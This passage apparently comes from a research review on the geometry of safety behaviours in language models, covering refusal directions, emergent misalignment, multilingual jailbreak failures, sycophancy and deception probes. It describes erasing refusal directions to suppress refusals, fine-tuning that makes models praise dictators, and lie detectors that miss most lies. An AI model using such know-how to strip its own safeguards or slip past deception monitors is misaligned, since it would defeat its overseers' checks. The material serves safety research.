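The team found similar overlaps in activation space. The main directions of the activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently closer to each other than to those for mathematics problems. They think this is compatible with the success of steering, which requires only that some direction influences refusal in a given model.

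### Large updates are not stiff directions

Ponkshe and colleagues call the main directions of the update "axes of general parameter sensitivity". Their projections partly support this, because the part of the update along those directions had more effect than a random part of equal length. But they did not measure curvature, and the largest components of an update need not lie along the stiffest directions.

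A quadratic loss might have two directions, one with curvature 100 and a minimum 0.01 away, and the other with curvature 0.1 and a minimum 1 away. With a step size of 0.01, a thousand steps of gradient descent move the model 0.01 along the stiff direction and 0.63 along the sloppy one. Training stops early along a stiff direction because a small move is enough to reach the minimum. Singular value decomposition would therefore rank the sloppy direction first, with a component 63 times as large, even though its curvature is a thousand times smaller.

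The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that take their protected directions from the largest parts of a safety update. It doesn't show whether the directions with the highest curvature for refusal are also stiff for other abilities. The curvature measurements on Llama-3.1 by Guo and colleagues don't show this either. They compared the eigenvalues for refusals and science questions, but two matrices can have different eigenvalues along the same directions or identical eigenvalues along different ones.

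### Narrow harmful training that spreads

Bad behaviour spreading from insecure code to unrelated subjects, as described earlier, is an example of emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Narrow training on bad advice can also cause emergent misalignment. If different kinds of harmful training move a model in the same direction, that direction might be specific to safety.

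*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues and by Arturi and colleagues as finding such convergence in activations and in weights. Nadaf tested for it in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. Their activation shifts scored an average of 0.90 on an index of agreement, compared with 0.11 for random updates of the same form.

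He also measured curvature, which few studies of shared harmful directions do. He built eight shared directions from the three weight updates. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of eight matched random directions, and it was concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio of the curvatures, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is 8 when all eight are equal. It was 3.6 for the shared directions and 7.1 for the random ones.

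The sensitive directions may not be specific to harm, because useful training might also pick out directions that are stiffer than random ones. Nadaf notes that he didn't build the same kind of set from harmless fine-tunes, and another of his measurements suggests that this comparison matters. He computed how well the first step of training on various texts aligned with the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for harmless chat, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. Insecure code pushed slightly harder along that gradient than the same code with an educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared.

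Nadaf blocked the shared activation directions by removing a small subspace, extracted from the model before any harmful training, from its activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the data taught, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the experiment can't show whether the model lost a harmful tendency or the ability to take on a character at all.

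A weaker intervention in weight space had a similar side effect. Preventing fine-tuning from moving the weights along the eight shared directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The share of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's score for depicting a bad adviser on request fell from 9.3 to 3.5, but was 9.6 when random directions were blocked instead. Playing a villain in a story is a legitimate ability that seems to use some of the same directions.

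Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for convergence in attention heads, the units through which a model passes information from one token to another. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and ranked 368 heads by how much each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for every version. The team then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the original model's heads:

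| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The answers remained coherent, so replacing the heads didn't simply break the models. In a version trained on good medical advice, replacing the heads hardly changed the preference between aligned and misaligned answers. We would expect this from a model with little misalignment to remove, and it doesn't show whether good medical training also relies on those heads. The three harmful datasets all contained reckless advice, so some convergence is unsurprising.

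In experiments with synthetic tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further between subjects when the model had learned the task well. One explanation it offers is that the model handles a well-learned task with the same computations in every subject. If harmful training altered those computations, its effects would then spread between subjects for the same reason that the effects of useful training do.

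### How overlap and specificity can coexist

The findings for and against sensitive directions being specific to safety are easier to reconcile if the directions for safety and usefulness overlap largely but not completely. Suppose refusal has curvature 100 along a unit vector s, arithmetic has curvature 100 along a unit vector u, and each has no curvature orthogonal to its vector. If the cosine between s and u is 0.9, their overlap by the measure above is 0.81.

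| Direction of movement | Curvature for refusal | Curvature for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Along s | 100 | 81 |
| Along u | 81 | 100 |
| In the plane of s and u, perpendicular to u | 19 | 0 |

Moving along s damages both abilities, much as deleting the most important weights did in Llama-2. The last row gives a direction that affects only refusal. By the quadratic rule, the model has to move only 2.3 times as far along it as along s to change refusal by the same amount. So one can find a direction specific to safety even though the overlap is high. But freezing that direction gives little protection, because training on arithmetic moves the model along u, where refusal is almost as sensitive as along s.

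Whether safety shares its sensitive directions with other tasks in real models depends on the overlap between their Fisher matrices, not just between their updates. Springer and colleagues report that a geometric overlap score predicts which fine-tuning tasks degrade alignment. This would be hard to explain if the directions were wholly separate.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) came close to the needed measurement in *SAFE-DRIFT*, although for behaviours other than refusal. They computed a Fisher matrix for a behaviour they wanted to preserve, using answers sampled from the model, and took its leading directions. They then measured what share of candidate training examples would help with a new task both through those directions and through the remaining ones. This share would be 25% if each contribution were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other.

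| New task | Behaviour to preserve | Share helping through both |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Avoiding social bias and common falsehoods | 77% |
| Programming | Level of stereotyping | 31% |
| Following instructions | General knowledge | 26% |
| Emotional support | School mathematics | 8% |

The amount of sharing seems to vary widely between pairs of behaviours, and it also affected training. In training on medical questions, choosing examples that avoided the sensitive directions reduced the drop in the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 6.9 points to 3.8. But the gain in medical accuracy also fell, from 3.3 points with randomly chosen examples to 1.5. In training on emotional support, mathematics scores improved with every selection method the team used.

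For refusal, the decisive experiment would start with two Fisher matrices measured at the same weights, F_safe on new harmful prompts and F_useful on useful tasks, with answers sampled from the model. If P projects onto the leading directions of F_useful, the share of refusal's curvature that lies within them is

tr(P F_safe P) / tr(F_safe),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This number needs a baseline, because any two behaviours that involve writing fluent English will share something. The same calculation with two useful skills, such as programming and medicine, would supply one.

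Researchers would then need to check that the curvature matters for behaviour. They could train the model on a useful task while blocking movement along the leading directions of F_safe, and compare the result with blocking the same number of directions that are equally stiff for an unrelated skill. If the directions are specific to safety, the model should still refuse and should learn the task about as well as it would without the block. If they are shared, the block should slow or stop learning. Running the same test on directions shared by several harmless fine-tunes would supply the control missing from the work on emergent misalignment.

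## How many directions carry refusal inside the model's activations

Useful and harmful fine-tuning may change the weights in overlapping ways, but adding a single vector to a model's activations can make it refuse. Estimates of how many activation directions have this effect range from one to at least five, partly because researchers count different things.

### The difference of means

The simplest way to find a refusal direction is to run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, average one layer's activations over each set, and subtract:

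r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that strongly influenced refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the part of the activations that lies along it made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones.

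These results show that refusal normally depends on r and that r is enough to cause a refusal. They don't show that r is the only such direction, or that it affects nothing else. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject and tone, so r, the difference between their average activations, includes those differences too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that erasing r lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8. Erasing a direction they found by another method lowered it only to 56.7.

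### Cones of directions

That other method starts with a random direction and improves it by gradient descent. The training rewards a direction if adding it causes refusals and erasing it prevents them without changing the answers to harmless prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of N perpendicular vectors with no negative weights, and every direction in it should control refusal.

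They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it. The weakest of these directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and the decline was faster in smaller Qwen models. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate refusal directions, since the activations have 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one.

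But a model can have a cone of directions that control refusal even if refusal depends on a single number. Suppose its activations have two entries and it refuses when x₁ + x₂ is above 4. Harmful prompts produce the activations (3, 3), which total 6. Erasing either entry lowers the total to 3, so the model no longer refuses. Erasing any direction between the two lowers the total to 3 or less, and adding any of these directions raises the total. They form a two-dimensional cone, although refusal depends only on the sum. If n entries contributed equally, erasing one would remove only 1/n of the total, so we would also expect the weakest directions to lose their effect as the cone grows.

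Wollschläger and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of separate mechanisms. They found that erasing one of two perpendicular directions in the early layers weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix their effects. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if erasing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer.

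Several refusal directions came close to meeting this condition. Each new one had less effect than the last, but all worked better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together prevented more refusals, and erasing four together had a larger effect than erasing the difference of means. The team concludes that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but x₁ and x₂ in the two-entry example are also independent, and erasing both has more effect than erasing either alone. The experiments are good evidence for several independent signals, but these signals might still feed into one decision.

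The search may also have missed some directions. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction in the search towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

### What safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied directions that training creates or strengthens. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a safeguard. The average harmfulness score of its answers fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they fitted a linear map, x → Wx + b, from the activations before training to those after it, and split W − I into components ordered by size.

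After training on written refusals, one component accounted for nearly all of the measured change in each of the first ten layers. The number needed then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to one in the last layer. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the number kept rising through the last layer. These counts leave out any shift that is the same for every prompt, which b captures.

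The largest component predicted refusal well in the later layers. Smaller ones responded to features of the jailbreaks, such as role-play or a fictional setting. In one handwritten prompt, the leading component at layer 14 contributed 0.517 to the main refusal component at layer 25, while one that responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" contributed −0.108. These opposite contributions fit the idea that several signals raise or lower a common refusal signal. But Llama already refused many requests before the experiment, so the components reflect what it learned about jailbreaks more than how it refuses in general.

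### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, or that they can't fulfil. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, ambiguous questions and mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

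A similarity of about 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common component than it seems. Two unrelated sets of prompts could produce that value, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the 11 kinds. Suppose the averages for two kinds are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, and the 60-degree angle at the harmless corner gives a cosine of exactly 0.5.

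Steering provides better evidence that these kinds of refusal have something in common. The team added each direction at various strengths and tested the model on 200 prompts. With every direction, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together along a similar curve. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. The team also used a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few learned features, and found many features shared by several kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds.

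Erasing the directions had less uniform effects than adding them. With the safety direction erased, the model stopped refusing most dangerous requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or impossible ones. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reduced refusals much more broadly. So adding any of these directions can make the model refuse, even though its normal refusals depend on different signals.

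Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, propose a more formal way to count directions. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if adding directions, up to t, improves control both when inducing the behaviour and when suppressing it, and adding more brings no further improvement. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, one direction worked about as well as several, and different ways of computing it gave different directions with similar effects.

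The result changed when Wang and colleagues instructed the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even five directions computed from these refusals did not give reliable control. Erasing them had little effect in Llama and damaged the answers in Qwen. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a richer geometry, but they took activations at the end of the request for harmful prompts and at the end of a finished answer for instructed refusals, when the model had already refused. Directions that identify a completed refusal may not be the ones that cause it, so the experiment doesn't show that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions.

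### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference of means combines the model's classification of a request as harmful with its refusal to comply, though either could occur without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a different direction for each. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction made them decline without changing whether they classified the instruction as harmful. The researchers report in their online summary that a model can classify a request as harmless and still refuse it.

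The choice of examples affects whether a study measures refusal or the harmfulness of the request. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a refusal with a compliant answer to each of 520 harmful prompts, so that the harmfulness of the request cancels out. Every refusal has the same wording, which reduces noise, but the paper acknowledges that the resulting direction may miss other ways of refusing.

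If recognition and refusal are separate, a safeguard can fail when the link between them is weak. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that tries to prevent this by coupling the two directions. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) looked for such failures by translating 385 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, into other languages. The full test covered 18 languages and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful prompts in the five languages with the most training data, and over 70% in the nine languages with the least. The team counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure, so some of these answers may have been useless.

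In many of the languages with somewhat limited training data, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the activations, even when the model complied. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the model detects the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. However, they trained a separate classifier for each language, and each could rely on differences in wording that the model doesn't use. In Yoruba and Zulu, which have very little training data, the classifiers performed close to chance in the late layers, so the model seems to fail to detect the harm in those languages.

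The team also built a five-dimensional cone for each model and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along each of its directions. Along the leading direction, this margin in English was 9.7 for Qwen, 6.1 for Aya and 2.8 for Llama. The averages over the other languages were 5.3, 3.8 and 0.75 respectively. Margins were much smaller along the remaining directions, and along the second, the average for the other languages was negative in Qwen and Aya. In the languages with the least training data, the margin was near zero even along the leading direction.

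Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages, but the margin's steep fall in English may come largely from their method. They started the cone from a difference of means and made the other directions perpendicular to it. If the margin is the distance between the two groups' averages, it must be zero along any direction perpendicular to the line between those averages. The leading direction's weakness in other languages is more informative, because the method does not force it.

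### Why the counts differ

Each of these studies has its own rule for what counts as a dimension:

| Study | What counts as a dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | A direction that controls refusal when added or erased | One is enough |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | A perpendicular axis of a cone in which every direction controls refusal | Up to five |
| Pan and colleagues | A component needed to explain a chosen share of the change from safety training | One in early layers, more in later ones |
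| Joad and colleagues | A distinct difference of means for a kind of refusal | Eleven directions, with one trade-off when added |
| Wang and colleagues | A direction that still improves control | One for harmful prompts |
| Ifebi and colleagues | A perpendicular direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts | One that carries over between languages |

These results can all be true of the same model. If ten signals feed into one refusal score, a study that measures the score will find one dimension, while a study that counts the signals could find ten.

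*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts the components that account for 80% of the variance in the activations, and finds substantially more for mistaken refusals of harmless prompts than for refusals of harmful ones. But activations also vary with the topic and length of a prompt, so a large count may reflect diverse prompts, even if most of the variation has no effect on refusal.

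### From activations to weights

None of these counts measures stiffness, which concerns the weights. To connect the two, take a layer that turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx. Let δ be the gradient of the refusal's log-probability with respect to y. It is the output-side error vector, and it describes how the output should move to make the refusal more likely. If the weights change by a small matrix ΔW, the output changes by ΔW x, and the log-probability changes by

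δᵀ(ΔW x), which is the sum over all i and j of δᵢ xⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ.

The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is therefore δᵢxⱼ, and the whole gradient is the outer product G = δxᵀ. For two prompts, multiplying the matching entries of the gradients and adding them up gives

⟨G₁, G₂⟩ = (δ₁·δ₂)(x₁·x₂).

The cosine similarity of the gradients is the cosine similarity of the error vectors times that of the inputs. It is close to 1 only if both of those similarities are. If the errors all lie along one direction but the inputs are perpendicular, the gradients are perpendicular too.

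Now suppose that every error vector equals cu, where u has length one, and that the inputs vary around a common mean m, so that x = m + z and z averages to zero. The Fisher matrix for this layer is

F = c² uuᵀ ⊗ (mmᵀ + Σ),

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. The leading eigenvalue is at least c²|m|², and all the eigenvalues add up to c²(|m|² + tr Σ). The stiffest direction therefore holds at least

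|m|² / (|m|² + tr Σ)

of the total curvature. The closer the inputs are to their mean, the more nearly the matrix has rank one.

We can also estimate the number of important directions from the similarities alone. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) shows that the average squared dot product between gradients from two tasks measures the overlap of their Fisher matrices. If both sets of gradients come from refusals, this average equals Σλ², the sum of the squared eigenvalues. When all the gradients have the same length, the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is one divided by their average squared cosine. With many prompts, an error similarity of 0.9 and an input similarity of 0.7 give a ratio of about 2.5. Lowering the input similarity to 0.1 while keeping the error similarity at 0.9 raises the ratio to about 120.

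### A 2-by-2 case

Let W turn two input features into two scores, one for refusing and one for complying, and let p be the probability of refusing. The error vector for a refusal is (1 − p)(1, −1), because training raises the refusal score and lowers the other by the same amount. Take two harmful prompts with inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1), and suppose that p is the same for both. Their gradients are

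G₁ = (1 − p)[2, 1; −2, −1] and G₂ = (1 − p)[2, −1; −2, 1].

The errors have a cosine similarity of 1 and the inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. W has four entries, so the Fisher matrix has four eigenvalues. With refusals as the given answers, the eigenvalues are 8(1 − p)², 2(1 − p)², 0 and 0. The stiffest direction raises the first feature's weight for refusing and lowers its weight for complying.

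| Inputs | Probability of refusing | Nonzero eigenvalues | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 80% |
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 0.99 | 0.0008 and 0.0002 | 80% |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |

In the last row, the errors still share one direction, but the inputs are perpendicular and the curvature is split evenly between two directions. Finding one activation direction that increases refusal is therefore not enough to predict that the weights have a single stiff direction.

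### Do real refusals fit this account?

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared weight gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat for 1,200 prompts of each of three types. Gradients for harmful prompts paired with refusals were similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions. Gradients for ordinary prompts and for harmless prompts that look dangerous, both paired with helpful answers, varied more.

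The team also paired the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts with refusals instead of helpful answers, which made the prompts' gradients more similar to those of the harmful prompts. This suggests that the refusals themselves account for part of the similarity. The test is close to the control missing from the Fisher measurements on Llama-3.1, although its harmless prompts still look dangerous.

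Refusal may lie along few directions partly because refusals often begin with the same token. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, analyses this at the model's final layer, where the error in the token scores is the target token's indicator vector minus the predicted probabilities. If every refusal starts with "I", the target part of the error is identical for all of them. Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the targets alone, the stable rank is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they start with 16 equally common tokens.

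In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, Labunets calculated how a training step on each of 60 refusals would change the activations. The stable rank of these changes was only about 1 to 3. In a middle layer, their leading direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the difference-of-means refusal direction, so the two are clearly related but far from identical.

He then varied the number of different tokens that began the refusals to 80 harmful prompts, from one to 16. More variety generally raised the stable rank of the gradients. In a separate experiment, he trained the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, stopping each run once the model refused at least 60% of them. When the openings were more varied, the stable rank was again higher, and erasing a single direction prevented fewer refusals. This is direct evidence that the wording of refusals influences how many directions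 refusal depends on, though it comes from one small model.

### What the link leaves out

Similar gradients across harmful prompts don't show that a direction affects only harmful prompts. In the 2-by-2 case, the stiffest direction depends on the harmful prompts' mean input, (2, 0), and harmless prompts may have a similar mean. A step along that direction changes the balance between refusing and complying for a harmless prompt with input (1.5, 0) by 75% as much as for the average harmful prompt. A gradient computed only on harmful prompts includes what they have in common with harmless prompts, which the difference of means subtracts.

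The derivation also covers only one layer and one token. Later tokens may have different errors and inputs, so a low rank for the first token doesn't guarantee a low rank for the whole answer.

Low rank in the activations does not determine the size of the curvature, which also depends on the model's confidence and the scale of its weights. In the table for the 2-by-2 case, greater confidence shrinks both eigenvalues, but the larger one still makes up 80% of the total.

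## Honesty and deference

Developers also train models to be honest and to defer to the people responsible for them. Researchers have found activation directions related to both behaviours, but many stop working when the kind of lie or agreement changes. Nobody appears to have measured how stiff honesty or deference is in weight space, so almost all the evidence concerns activations.

### Honesty and accuracy

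A model is accurate if its statements are true, and honest if it states what it represents as true. If it learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats that date, it is honest but inaccurate. Researchers can't look up what a model represents, so they usually ask it a question neutrally and treat a consistent answer as its belief. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) follows the Liars' Bench benchmark in defining a lie as an assertion that contradicts this belief. Under this definition, a wrong answer is an error rather than a lie if the model also gives it when under no pressure.

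A direction that separates true statements from false ones may not detect dishonesty. Most work on truth directions uses statements that researchers wrote. It tests whether the model represents which of them are true, but not whether the model's own answers match what it represents.

### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. As with refusal, a difference of means gives a usable direction. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed general methods for reading and controlling such representations and applied them to truthfulness and lying, among other examples.

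These directions can arise without any safety training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones. Separating true from false helped the model predict what came next. It first memorised individual facts and later developed a linear truth direction.

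Early probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) often failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the mean activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Going from false to true moves the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The dot product of these two moves is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G and t_P are equally long, the moves are perpendicular, and a probe that learned only from affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones.

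Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. A classifier based on it correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more realistic lies that a model produced.

Other counts differ slightly. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2, but one of them only marks whether a sentence contains a negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.938 for a single truth axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.989 for a probe that could use the whole activation vector. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

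The best direction also depends on the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge correctness was enough to change the geometry of these directions.

### From falsehoods to lies

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well truth directions generalise in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but these probes barely beat chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In those examples, the model had answered a science question when asked neutrally, then switched to a different answer because a user who claimed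 expertise preferred it. This tests honesty because it compares the model's answer with the one it gave earlier.

A probe trained on all the data together detected every kind of falsehood, so a general truth direction exists, but training on one kind of falsehood doesn't find it. The team also extracted five perpendicular general directions. After removing these and others that several kinds of truth shared, they still found directions that worked for one kind and were close to chance on the rest. This shows that one direction doesn't hold all the information about truth, but it doesn't establish how many directions are needed, because the team chose how many to extract.

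Chat training seems to have increased the separation between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

Steering along truth directions had small effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of an incorrect one by about 5% on average, and the general truth direction lowered it by about 7%. By contrast, adding a refusal direction can make a model decline harmless requests. The comparison is rough because the steering strengths differ and the truth-steering test used factual questions with no pressure to lie.

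Other work on deception also finds that a small subspace exists but is hard to locate. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A probe using 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations nearly matched one trained directly on the new kind of deception. But they needed labelled examples of the new kind to choose those components. Ranking components by simpler statistics failed, and a language model used as a judge only partly identified the right ones.

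In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. Using the single best probe for every case raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by up to 0.108. They picked the matched probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. The wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, which suggests that many probes respond to how the task is framed as well as to deception.

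### Lies about knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues built directions without any labelled lies. They had models play deceptive and honest roles, then took the difference between the mean activations for the two roles. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this role direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across kinds of lie, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes tested on kinds they hadn't been trained on. The role direction also did better than ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma models, but in Qwen2.5-72B it scored 0.453, worse than both chance and the ordinary probes.

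Wording explains some of the success. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have answered correctly elsewhere. Nearly all the lies are denials and most of the honest answers aren't, so simply checking for a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. A fairer test compares lies with honest denials that have identical wording. On this test, the role direction scored 0.721 in Llama, which is within the range of random directions (up to 0.733).

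The team built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. In separating lies from honest denials with identical wording, the direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the random range in both. It barely exceeded that range in Qwen and fell inside it in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The direction may reflect what a model knows, but the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, which could also have affected the scores.

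For monitoring, the share of lies that a detector catches matters more than its AUROC. These are the results for Llama when each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest answers:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Role direction | 0.899 | 47% |
| Role and knowledge directions together | 0.906 | 38% |
| Probe trained on instructed lies | 0.778 | 32% |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 21% |

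All six detectors that the team tested this way caught fewer than half of the lies in each of the four models. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, the best detector in the table would catch 47 lies and wrongly flag 99 honest answers, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

The role direction did affect behaviour. In 27 role-play scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact, adding the direction reduced the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. The answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may change the role the model plays more than its honesty in particular.

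### Two kinds of deference

Sycophancy is yielding to a user's opinion or flattering the user. Corrigibility is accepting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for the model. Developers generally want less sycophancy and more corrigibility, but if both depended on one direction for deference, reducing sycophancy along it would also reduce corrigibility, and increasing corrigibility would also increase sycophancy.

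Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits. Their method automates the difference of means so that researchers can monitor or change traits such as sycophancy. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also uses persona vectors, defines sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. This definition combines praise with agreement, though the two may have separate directions.

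Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement with a false claim, genuine agreement with a true one, and praise. They used users' claims about simple facts and sums, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

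Steering largely kept the behaviours apart too. Each cell below gives the average change in the behaviour that the team steered, followed by the largest average change in another behaviour, both in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6, 1.0 | 8.7, 0.4 | 9.3, 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4, 1.5 | 4.1, 0.2 | 3.9, 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1, 0.6 | 7.6, 2.2 | 38.8, 7.9 |

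The effect was smaller in open-ended conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B concede 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5 turns, compared with 0.02 turns earlier for steering along the genuine-agreement direction.

A less careful contrast gives a less specific direction. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, subtracted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mean activation when it agreed from its mean when it disagreed, then tested the resulting direction on opposite claims about the same topics. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering cut agreement from 93% to about 10%. But it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as "the Earth is round", from 96% to about 82%.

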